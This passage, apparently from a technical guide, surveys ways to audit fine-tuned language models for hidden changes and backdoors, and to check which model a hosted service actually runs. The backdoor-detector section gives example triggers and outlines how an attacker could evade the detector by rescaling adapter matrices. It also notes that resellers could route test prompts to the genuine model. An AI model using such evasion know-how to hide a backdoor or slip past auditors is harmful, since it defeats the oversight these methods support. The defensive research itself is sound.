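Two of the three tests used prompts that the researchers chose to suit the behaviour. Someone who doesn't know what to ask would have to try many prompts, perhaps on subjects taken from a Diff Mining run. The backdoor test used random prompts, but the backdoor was leaky. Even without amplification, the model sometimes wrote the phrase when the trigger was absent, which Goodfire notes a perfect backdoor would never do.

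The auditor also has to tune α, because too high a value makes the text incoherent. A suitable value depends on how far training has moved the logits, which is why it was 0.3 in one test and 20 in another. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens start out very unlikely, the α needed to make them appear may be too high for coherent text. Their method can still count such tokens because it doesn't need to generate text.

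### Traces in internal activity

If the auditor can record the models' internal activity as well as their outputs, the first few tokens of unrelated text may be enough to show what fine-tuning changed. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a fine-tuned model and its base on 10,000 web texts. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the base's middle-layer activity from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over the texts, which gave one list of numbers per position.

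They then turned the lists into words in two ways. They inserted each difference into a short neutral prompt and recorded which tokens the model predicted next. They also used each difference for activation steering while the model answered ordinary questions. When steered this way, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

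Minder and colleagues tested 33 deliberately altered models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had learned from harmful advice, six played a game about a secret word, and one had learned to prefer cats. GPT-5, acting as the auditor, received the words and steered answers and tried to work out what each model had learned. It could also question both the model and its base. A second language model graded its reports from 1 to 5.

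| What GPT-5 had | Grade 2 or better | Grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Activity differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activity differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions, no differences | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false facts, grade 2 required only naming the subject, such as cake baking, so the 91% is the share of models for which GPT-5 got the general idea. It got most of the details for fewer than a third.

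The differences also remained useful with a more distant base. For ten of the models with false facts, Minder and colleagues used the version from before chat training as the base, instead of the chat model that had been fine-tuned. GPT-5 did about as well as before, which is encouraging for auditors who can't find the exact base.

But the models may have been unusually easy to read. Each model's training examples were all about one subject, so the model could predict them better by always favouring that subject. To check this, Minder and colleagues restored the base model's activity only along the direction of the average difference. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning texts. Two became better at predicting unrelated web text, while the result for the third, Gemma 3 1B, was unclear.

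More varied training data weakened the traces. Adding 4,000 unrelated texts to 40,000 fine-tuning texts reduced them considerably, and with equal numbers of each, GPT-5 never averaged above grade 2. In one model, Llama 3.2 1B, the added texts also made the false facts harder to learn, so the weaker traces there may partly reflect weaker behaviour. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained test models may be unrealistic stand-ins for normal fine-tuning. The 91% is therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work on a commercial fine-tune with many kinds of data.

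Kocher and colleagues studied this problem in a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had learned the cake-baking facts. They varied the amount of unrelated text from none to twice the amount of fine-tuning text. At every ratio, their word lists contained more relevant tokens than the activity differences did, and GPT-5 wrote better reports using the word lists. The comparison covers one small model and one subject, and three of the researchers worked on both methods. Still, an auditor with full access to a model has no reason to skip the test that needs fewer resources.

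### One update, many possible files

Weight files let the auditor look for changes without choosing any text or prompts at all. With an adapter, however, the numbers in the file are partly arbitrary. The model uses only the product BA, and for any invertible r by r matrix G,

(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA

Infinitely many pairs of matrices therefore give exactly the same model. For example, a rank-1 adapter for a tiny layer could have B = (3, 4) as a column and A = (0, 2) as a row. Another file could contain B = (6, 8) and A = (0, 1). In both cases, the product BA is the matrix with rows (0, 6) and (0, 8). The two files have different hashes, and a program that compared their numbers one by one would wrongly report that the adapters differ.

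Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, remove this ambiguity before they analyse an adapter. They first use QR decomposition, which splits a matrix into perpendicular columns of length 1 (Q) and a small square matrix (R):

B = Q_B R_B and Aᵀ = Q_A R_A, so BA = Q_B (R_B R_Aᵀ) Q_Aᵀ

For a rank-16 adapter, the matrix in brackets is only 16 by 16. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then writes it as a sum of components, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength, called its singular value. Multiplying by Q_B and Q_A converts the directions back to full size. In Han and colleagues' timing test, this method took 0.8 milliseconds, compared with 73 milliseconds for decomposing the full product.

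In the small example, both files give the same single component, with input direction (0, 1), output direction (0.6, 0.8) and singular value 10. At higher ranks, a component's two directions can both flip sign, and components with equal singular values can mix, so the software also needs a fixed convention for these cases.

Han and colleagues trained a network to predict facts about an adapter from its components. They made four large collections of adapters and used 80% of each for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

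| What each adapter learned from | Adapters | What the network predicted | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of one celebrity | 10,177 | 40 facial attributes | AUROC 0.90 |
| One photo of a bird | 11,788 | 312 attributes of the bird | AUROC 0.74 |
| One short text | 20,000 | Which of 28 emotions it expressed | AUROC 0.61 |
| Science questions (ARC-Easy) | 10,000 | The adapter's accuracy on the science test | Average error 0.32 points |

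AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen adapter with the attribute scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance. The result for emotions is only a little better than chance. All 10,000 adapters in the accuracy test had learned the same task from the same data with different training settings, so the impressive predictions there don't show that the network could predict how well an unfamiliar adapter would perform on an unfamiliar task.

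The network predicts only the property it was trained to predict, so before an auditor can use it on an unknown adapter, somebody must choose that property and train thousands of adapters for which it is known. Han and colleagues also worked only with separate adapter files. If someone has merged the adapter into the base model, the auditor can subtract the base weights to recover an approximate update, but rounding errors throughout the matrix mean that the update no longer has a low rank. Diff Mining avoids this problem because it needs only the merged model's outputs.

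### A detector with no errors

In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) test only whether each adapter contains a backdoor, such as one that makes the model write "HACKED" whenever the input contains "cf". They expected a simple rule like this to concentrate the adapter's update in a few strong components.

Their detector examines one layer of the model. Attention, the part of a layer that combines information from different tokens, uses four weight matrices, known as query, key, value and output. For the update to each matrix, the detector measures:

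- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries
- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁ / Σσ
- the entropy, −Σ π log π, where π is each singular value's share of the total
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are far larger than the rest

Suppose a rank-4 update has singular values 4, 4, 4 and 4. The largest has a share of 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. If the values are 13, 1, 1 and 1, the share is 0.81 and the entropy is 0.69. The detector associates updates like the second with a backdoor.

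Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate backdoor detector for each of three small models: Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Each detector takes five statistics for each of four matrices and uses logistic regression to turn these 20 numbers into a score. They trained each one on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each kind. All three classified every test adapter correctly.

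This result is weak evidence about how the detector would perform on adapters from other sources. The backdoored adapters in its training and test sets used the same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", and the same poisoning rates (1%, 3% or 5% of an adapter's training examples). The harmless test adapters were trained on four of the eight datasets used for the harmless training adapters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues name those datasets, but for the backdoored adapters they list only triggers and poisoning rates. If the two groups also differed in their ordinary training data, the detector could have learned that difference. A stricter test would use pairs of adapters trained identically except for the poisoned examples.

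The detector could also perform differently at other ranks and layers. The main test used only rank 16 at layer 21. For other settings, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues reported a combined measure of how separable the groups were, scaled from 0 to 1, instead of the detector's accuracy. At layer 21, this measure was 0.61 for rank 8, 0.79 for rank 16 and 0.75 for rank 32. At layer 9, it was only 0.07 for rank 16. The detector is also designed for adapters that update all four attention matrices, but many adapters change fewer. For example, every adapter in Han and colleagues' collections changed only the query and value matrices.

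An operator also cannot reuse the detector on another base model, because the most informative statistic differed between models. It was kurtosis for Llama, the share of the largest singular value for Qwen, and entropy for Gemma. Each new base model therefore needs its own labelled collection of adapters.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector, and they suggest that one who did might spread the update over more components. An easier trick may be to halve B and double the adapter's strength, s. This would leave the model's behaviour unchanged but halve two of the five statistics, because the formulas for the statistics use BA and leave out s. Whether this fools a detector depends on how heavily it relies on those two. Multiplying BA by s before measuring would prevent the trick.

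The detector raised no false alarms on the 50 harmless adapters in the test, but that sample is too small to show that the detector is accurate enough to screen a public site, even if the site's adapters resemble those tested. The true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, which would mean 600 false alarms among 10,000 harmless adapters. A flag from this detector is a reason to examine an adapter further, and a pass is weak evidence that the adapter is safe.

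### Attacks that the detector has not seen

In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) studied what happens when the backdoor changes. They trained a language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, to take another network's weights as input and answer fixed questions about them, such as whether the network has dead neurons. The model can do this without a base for comparison. They trained it on about 4,400 tiny networks that had various harmless defects but no backdoors.

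They then tested it on 50 clean and 50 backdoored networks, scoring each by how many of its answers suggested an anomaly. The AUROC was 0.93 with a standard backdoor and 0.81 with a mixture of four types. For each type, the table compares the method with a hand-made statistic designed to detect the standard backdoor.

| Type of backdoor | Language model | Hand-made statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.89 | 0.93 |
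| Trained to avoid known statistics | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Much weaker than standard | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Trigger in the last position | 0.74 | 0.52 |

The statistic beats the language model on the attack it was made for but does no better than guessing on two others. In a separate test on standard backdoors alone, the best statistic of this kind scored only 0.75, so the exact figures vary considerably between batches. The pattern is still a reason for caution about detectors that have been tried on only one kind of attack. Kabra and colleagues also cite Pitzalis and colleagues, who found that good results on familiar backdoors did not carry over to unseen ones.

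The language model performs more evenly but is not accurate enough for routine use. At the setting that caught 94% of standard backdoors, it also flagged 20% of clean networks. If ten networks in a thousand had backdoors, it would flag about nine of them along with 198 clean ones. Scale is a greater obstacle, because the networks had only about 2,000 parameters each, far fewer than a single weight matrix in an ordinary language model. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that feeding in all the weights becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

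### Training a model to describe its own change

Most of these methods return words, scores or examples that somebody has to interpret. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, aim for a plain description. They train an extra adapter that can be attached to a fine-tuned model to make it answer questions such as "What topic were you trained on?" The method requires access to the weights to attach the adapter, but it also involves running the model to get the answer.

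To get examples with known answers, they made 4,760 small adapters. Each made the model bring up one hidden topic, such as basketball, but only when the message began with a secret code. They trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A language model scored its answers from 1 to 5. In a second experiment, they trained another describing adapter on 8,760 adapters, each trained on one invented news event, and asked it for the headline. The table gives the average scores for Qwen3-4B.

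| Method | Hidden topics | News headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Describing adapter trained on hidden topics | 4.76 | 1.25 |
| Describing adapter trained on news | 1.22 | 4.22 |
| Asking the model without a describing adapter | 1.21 | 1.00 |

Each describing adapter works very well on the kind of change it was trained on, where it can handle some variation, and is almost useless on the other kind. When Goel and colleagues replaced the secret code with an invisible character at a random position, the describing adapter still scored 4.58 on hidden topics. It also worked on higher-rank adapters, though less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B.

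The describing adapter could not find the triggers. When Goel and colleagues retrained it to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, it got none of the 100 test cases right in any of the five models they tried. An auditor might therefore learn that a model has a hidden behaviour involving basketball but not what triggers it, and so be unable to run a swap test. Amplification might help if the backdoor leaks.

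Goel and colleagues acknowledge that the describing adapter may also interfere with the change it is meant to describe. Since every adapter in the first training set had a hidden topic, the auditor should also try the method on harmless adapters to see how often it names a topic that isn't there.

### Choosing a method

Kocher and colleagues recommend Diff Mining as one of the first steps in an audit, which makes sense because it requires few resources. The auditor can ask both models about the resulting topics, use amplification to look for rare answers, and then measure anything suspicious with normal sampling. The weight-based methods are most useful to someone who has to sort many adapters for the same base model and has the resources to build a labelled collection.

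| Method | Access needed | Main cost | What a clean result does not rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff Mining | Probabilities of all tokens from both models | 30,000 positions through each model | Changes that appear only in other kinds of text, or that make words rarer |
| Amplification | The same, for every token generated | Running two models together for each answer | Behaviours that the chosen prompts don't bring out; backdoors that don't leak |
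| Activity differences | Internal activity of both models | Five tokens from each of 10,000 texts, then interpretation | Behaviours learned from varied data |
| W2T | Separate adapter files | Thousands of labelled adapters for each question | Anything outside the labels |
| Five-statistic detector | Separate adapter files that change all four attention matrices | About 500 labelled adapters for each base | Other triggers and training recipes; an attacker who knows the test |
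| Weight Oracles | One model's weights, no base | Training on thousands of networks | Any backdoor in a model of realistic size, where the method is untested |
| Describing adapter | The changed model's weights, and the means to run it | Thousands of labelled adapters for each kind of change | Other kinds of change |

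## Checking whether two deployments run the same model

An auditor who has traced a behaviour to a set of weights or an adapter will want to know which other deployments use the same component. An auditor who has the files from both deployments can compare their hashes. If one is a hosted service, the auditor can only send it requests and compare the answers statistically, which is less certain.

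### Comparing files

SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash function, computes 256 bits from a file of any size. It mixes every part of the file into every part of the result, so changing one bit of the file flips about half the bits of the hash. The chance that two different files have the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so an auditor who finds the same hash for two weight files can treat them as identical.

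Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't show how similar they are. If someone changes one weight in a model, the new hash will differ from the old one in about 128 of its 256 bits, and so will the hash of an unrelated model.

Identical weights can be stored in files with different hashes, for example if one copy is saved in four files and the other in five. The auditor can avoid this problem by loading both models and hashing each weight matrix separately. If someone has merged in an adapter that changes only the query and value matrices, the hashes of all the other matrices will still match. Hashing each matrix doesn't help with a quantised copy, because rounding changes nearly every matrix.

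A manifest is a list of files with the hash of each. It has to cover more than the weights, because two deployments with the same weights can still differ in other parts.

| Part | What can differ when the weights match |
|---|---|
| Adapter and its settings | Whether an adapter is active, and at what strength |
| Tokenizer | Which tokens the model receives for the same text |
| Chat template | Role markers and any default system message |
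| Sampling settings | How the software chooses each token |
| System prompt and instruction files | The model's standing instructions |
| Stored memory | Text from earlier sessions |

The operator should also record the launch command and the software versions, because some options, such as vLLM's switch for ignoring the publisher's sampling settings, leave no trace in the model folder. Memory changes as an agent works, so a hash of it is valid only for the moment the operator took it.

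### Signatures and bills of materials

Anyone who can alter a file can also alter an unsigned manifest to match. To prevent this, the publisher signs the manifest with a private key, and other people check the signature with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). One signature covers the hashes of all the files in a bundle, which can include weights, configuration, tokenizers and datasets.

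A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed these files and that nobody has changed them since. It doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone tampers with a model during training, the publisher may unknowingly sign the result. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the format, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training runs. Someone could also download a Llama model, alter it and sign it under their own name, so the person checking has to specify whose signature they expect.

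A signature on a model's files does not prove that a server is using them. Sharif notes in an Internet-Draft that Sigstore, the signing system that OpenSSF recommends, covers stored model files but not the answers a model gives.

Adoption was still partial in July 2026. Maruseac said Nvidia was signing new models on its own hub, and the upload software for Kaggle, another model-sharing site, generated signatures automatically. He hoped frameworks such as PyTorch would eventually refuse to load a model whose signature fails verification. Version 1.1 of the signing software had come out around October 2025, and version 1.2 was due soon.

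Version 2 should put several signed statements about a model into one file, such as a statement that model B is a quantised version of model A. This would help auditors, because the hashes of A and B don't show that the models are related. The group had not settled on a format. Its initial proposal puts each statement on its own line, so somebody could remove a statement by deleting its line. The group also plans to extend signing to AGENTS.md and other files that agents load.

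An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and other components that went into a system. CycloneDX and SPDX, two formats for these lists, can record that one model was derived from another, but Sharif points out that they don't verify this cryptographically. An auditor should therefore treat the entry as the supplier's claim. OpenSSF wants to use a tool called GUAC to generate these lists automatically from signed records, but this depends on developers signing what they produce at each stage of training.

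### Comparing answers

Without the files, the auditor can compare what the two deployments write. A single pair of answers is no use, because even identical weights can give different answers to the same prompt. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare many answers at once:

1. Choose a set of prompts. Gao and colleagues used 25 extracts from Wikipedia in five languages and asked for a continuation.
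2. Collect about ten answers per prompt from each deployment, with the same settings. The reference can be a copy of the published weights that the auditor runs, or the same service at an earlier date.
3. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token. If the service returns only text, compare characters instead.
4. Calculate the distance D = (average matches within the reference answers) + (average matches within the suspect answers) − 2 × (average matches between the two sets).
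5. Shuffle all the answers together, split them at random into two new sets and recalculate D. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a D at least as large as the real one.

For example, suppose that every answer is one word. The reference outputs "cat" 70% of the time and "dog" 30%, while the suspect outputs each word 50% of the time. Two reference answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two suspect answers match with probability 0.50, and a reference answer matches a suspect answer with probability 0.50 too. The distance is 0.58 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.08. It would be zero if both deployments had the same probabilities.

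Counting matches position by position makes the test efficient, but it can miss differences in how words combine. If one model writes "red car" half the time and "blue bus" the other half, and another model does the same with "red bus" and "blue car", the distance between them is zero because both models produce the same words with the same frequencies at each position.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It could usually detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Replacing the whole model was the easiest change to detect. When comparing characters, the test always detected swaps between 13 models, except within the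 Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75% for some pairs.

### Audits of commercial services

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (separately addressed model services) from nine providers of Llama models. They flagged an endpoint only if its answers differed from those from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights, and 11 of the 31 did. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

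Some differences were large. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But its answers were also less varied than they should have been, so a sampling setting might explain the distance just as well as different weights would. Results also depended on the prompts. Fireworks' Llama-3.1 8B passed on Wikipedia text but failed on coding and general instructions. All of Together AI's endpoints passed, and the paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

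*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) audited a riskier part of the market, resellers that offer access to models such as GPT-5 without the developers' regional restrictions and don't disclose where they send requests. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. They used LLMmap, a program that sends a model set questions and finds the known model whose answers are most similar. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. At two resellers, the supposed GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4 9B, a small open model.

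They also ran Model Equality Testing on the same 24 endpoints. Eleven failed the test on competition maths problems and 16 failed it on graduate-level science questions. The two audits covered different kinds of seller, so these rates don't show that services have become less faithful since 2024.

An endpoint can pass such tests and still behave differently on important tasks. LLMmap identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers, and all three passed Model Equality Testing on the maths problems. On medical exam questions, however, the model scored about 37% through the resellers and 83.8% through Google. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. As in a swap test, the prompts should therefore include some that have already produced the behaviour.

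To measure error rates, Zhang and colleagues set up three endpoints that served the claimed model and three that served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the claimed model in 3% of tests and missed substitutes in 5%. Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged the claimed model in 4.7% and missed substitutes in 18.7%. Because the test used only six endpoints, these rates may not apply to other substitutions.

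### Cheaper tests and their blind spots

Newer tests use much shorter answers. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask a model to pick from a few options, such as numbers or colours, because different models pick different options most often. Their audit uses five such questions and 250 requests in total. It cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models whose costs they analysed.

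Each question gives its own p-value, and Miao and colleagues combine the five with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

T = average of tan[π(0.5 − p)], and overall p ≈ 0.5 − arctan(T) / π

If one question gives p = 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the overall value is about 0.005. A plain average would be 0.4 and would hide the one question that separated the models.

They report high detection rates across 240 possible swaps among 16 models. But for some models, the test failed after even a minor configuration change, although the endpoint was still running the same model. *API-TAIL* (2026) objects more generally that comparing a service with a single reference deployment confuses substitution with legitimate choices, such as a default system prompt or a different temperature.

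*KBF* (2026) tries to avoid this with questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, chosen because the official service answers them consistently. It detected all 155 tested substitutions that would save a reseller money, and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. That result is still compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to about 17%.

How much a configuration change matters depends on the auditor's purpose. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) excludes changes in temperature and reasoning effort from its audit because a reseller makes no extra profit from them. Someone tracing a behaviour can't ignore these settings, because a lower default reasoning effort was one of the faults behind the complaints about Claude Code.

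A service may also send only some requests to a substitute. If it does this for a fraction f of them, every difference in the answer probabilities is multiplied by f, and the distance D, which depends on the squares of those differences, is multiplied by f². In the cat and dog example, a service that used the second model for a tenth of its requests would have a distance of 0.0008 instead of 0.08, and detecting the substitution would take roughly 100 times as many answers. A service that recognises the test questions could also send those to the genuine model and everything else to the substitute.

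### Watching an endpoint for changes

An auditor who has already tested a service needs to know if it changes afterwards. Running Model Equality Testing every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper method, which sends only the letter "x" and asks for one token of output and the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log-probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests. It then takes the difference between the old and new averages for each token, and uses the mean size of these differences in a shuffling test like the one above.

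Three methods were compared on 290 altered versions of five small models. The AUROC measures how well each method distinguishes altered models from unaltered ones, and the cost is for hourly tests at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | AUROC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

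The alterations were fine-tuning, adapters, random noise and the removal of some weights. Tracking could detect a single step of full fine-tuning, but adapters were harder for every method. For one of the models, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Chauvin and colleagues measured how far each kind of training moved the weights:

| Training steps | Adapter | Full fine-tuning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | about 3,000 |
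| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | about 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

An adapter trained for 256 steps had moved the model about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the adapter's low rank, since a rank-8 update can reproduce only part of a full one, but low rank can't be the whole explanation. The largest matrices these adapters changed are 896 × 896, and the best rank-8 approximation to an update with those dimensions is at most √(896/8) ≈ 11 times smaller than the update itself.

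The training settings probably account for much of the rest. The adapters changed only the attention matrices and were trained at the same very low learning rate as full fine-tuning. An adapter's B matrix normally starts at zero, so at that rate the product BA grows slowly. Developers usually train adapters at much higher rates, so an ordinary adapter may be easier to detect than these were.

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, and 34 of these changes affected open-weight models. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, while xAI and Fireworks did not reply. In one case the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, which suggests a change to the tokenizer rather than the weights.

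Tracking works only where the service returns log-probabilities. On OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, 23% of the reachable endpoints did. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement by using prompts for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the model sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights breaks the tie, so the model gives the same token every time.

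If two tokens are equally likely, three answers will all agree by chance a quarter of the time, so one prompt is not enough. With five prompts, the chance that all three answers agree on every prompt is (1/4)⁵, or about 1 in 1,000. The method found at least one suitable prompt on 78% of the 131 endpoints in its largest search.

In a separate trial, it monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct to a different 14-billion-parameter model. The notice makes this change better evidence than the unconfirmed ones in the earlier study. Such a redirect can make a behaviour appear or vanish even when the operator has changed nothing in their own deployment.

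### Identifying a model from old conversations

Sometimes the auditor has only conversation logs, perhaps from a service that has since closed. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, attribute such records to one of a fixed list of models. Their method has three steps:

1. A separate open model reads each prompt and answer, and the software records its internal activity at every token of the answer.
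2. The software reduces this to the average activity and a measure of how it shifts from the beginning of the answer to the end. A simple classifier turns these numbers into a probability for each candidate.
3. The software adds up the logarithms of each candidate's probabilities over all the answers, and chooses the highest total.

Weak evidence adds up quickly. If each answer favours model A over model B by 0.6 to 0.4, ten independent answers favour A by 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1.

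Liu and colleagues tested this on 100 models that had answered the same 500 prompts, mostly about software work. The classifier had never seen the test prompts. It named the right model 50.4% of the time from one answer and 96.2% from 100 answers. With 100 answers, it made 19 mistakes out of 500, all between models of the same family. An auditor can therefore be more confident about the family than about the exact version.

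Accuracy fell sharply on other kinds of text. With 100 answers, it was 50.5% when each was cut to 64 tokens and 15.9% when each was cut to 32. On mathematical proofs it was 33.0%. The method also always picks a model from its list, so it will give a wrong name if the true model is missing, and it can't detect that a model has changed. Combining evidence from 100 answers is valid only if the same model wrote them all, which wouldn't be true of a service that mixes models.

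### False alarms

If an auditor tests 1,000 unchanged endpoints at the 5% level, about 50 will fail by chance. Testing a single unchanged endpoint every hour for a year would give about 438 false alarms. Chauvin and colleagues therefore counted a change in a commercial service only when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms.

One remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 endpoints this gives a threshold of 0.00005, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. The auditor then needs well over 20,000 random shuffles per test to measure p-values that small. The lower threshold also means the auditor will miss more real changes.

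Another is to repeat the test with new answers whenever an endpoint fails. The table applies the error rates that Zhang and colleagues measured for Model Equality Testing to an invented group of 1,000 endpoints, 100 of which use a substitute model. The calculation assumes the errors in the two tests are independent.

| Rule for flagging | Substitutes flagged (of 100) | Honest endpoints flagged (of 900) |
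|---|---|---|
| One failure | 81 | 42 |
| Two failures in a row | 66 | 2 |

About a third of the endpoints flagged after one test serve the claimed model. A second test reduces that share to about 3%, but the auditor misses 15 more endpoints that serve a substitute.

Repeating the test removes only false alarms caused by chance. A deployment with the right weights and an unusual system prompt will keep failing, so the auditor should ask the operator for the configuration before concluding that the weights differ. A deployment whose weights contain a backdoor can also keep passing if no test prompt includes the trigger.

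## Judging whether an audit of one copy holds for another

Two deployments can run the same model and still show a behaviour at different rates. An audit of one copy may therefore not hold for another, such as a 4-bit version on a laptop or the same weights on another company's server. Whether it does depends on how the copies differ and on how large a change in the rate would matter.

### Why exact copies give different answers

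Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different sum. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In the 16-bit format BF16, the next value above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 1 and 0.0016 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In a 32-bit format, both orders give the same result.

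A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts, adds up the parts at the same time and then combines the results. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests affects the shape of the matrices. The software decides how to split the sums partly from that shape, so the same request can get slightly different token probabilities on a busy server than on a quiet one.

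These differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run, but 46.64% and 46.65% in another. Software that always picks the most likely token therefore wrote "know" in the first run and "have" in the second, and the answers diverged from there.

Yuan and colleagues tested four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. In BF16, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME'24 competition problems had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 combinations. In 32-bit arithmetic, the standard deviation was zero. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems. If the model had an even chance of solving each one, random sampling would give a standard deviation of √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or 9.1 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's standard deviation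 was only 1.04 points.

The rounding differences therefore look much like the effect of drawing a new random sample. They change individual answers but not necessarily the underlying rate, so an auditor should compare rates over many inputs.

### What has to match for identical output

An auditor may still want to reproduce one harmful answer exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified versions of vLLM and Transformers repeatedly and got log-probabilities that were identical in every bit, provided that these things stayed the same:

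- the model of GPU
- the exact weights, in the number format the deployment uses
- the way the operator splits the model across several GPUs
- the software versions, including the low-level routines called kernels
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

This list covers only the model's calculations. If the software picks tokens at random, the auditor also needs the sampling settings and the random seed.

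Cankaya tested the effect of other users' requests by keeping one request fixed and varying the rest of the batch. The number of other requests often changed the fixed request's log-probabilities, but their content never did. Some neighbouring batch sizes, such as 4 and 5, could give identical results. During prompt processing, batch size had no effect once the prompt was longer than about 4,000 tokens.

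A software update can have a larger effect. Moving from version 11.8 to 12.1 of CUDA, Nvidia's GPU software, changed a model's internal activity by 1% to 5%, whereas moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing on the GPU tested. Cankaya also found one kernel for quantised weights that adds partial sums in whatever order they finish. Its results varied between runs even when everything on the list was fixed. Switching to a different kernel for the same kind of weights stopped the variation.

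Operators can also use kernels whose results don't depend on batch size. Cankaya reports that Thinking Machines Lab built such kernels in 2025, which reduced throughput by about 20%, and that DeepSeek claims the ones in its V4 models add minimal overhead. Operators who keep their existing kernels can instead record the batch size, which is one whole number per step.

Exact reproduction is useful for investigating a single incident. It doesn't show how often a behaviour occurs on a server with different GPUs or software, so the auditor still has to compare rates.

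### The same weights in different software

An inference engine is the program that loads a model's weights and generates text. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, compared five of them with Transformers as the reference. They used the same 16-bit weights, GPU and prompts, always chose the most likely token and ran one request at a time. The table shows the percentage of school maths problems solved by each of two of their five models.

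| Engine | DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5 | 90.8 |
| vLLM | 78.3 | 90.5 |
| SGLang | 78.2 | 90.5 |
| llama.cpp | 78.2 | 90.5 |
| LMDeploy | 73.5 | 90.5 |
| Ollama | 61.9 | 90.8 |

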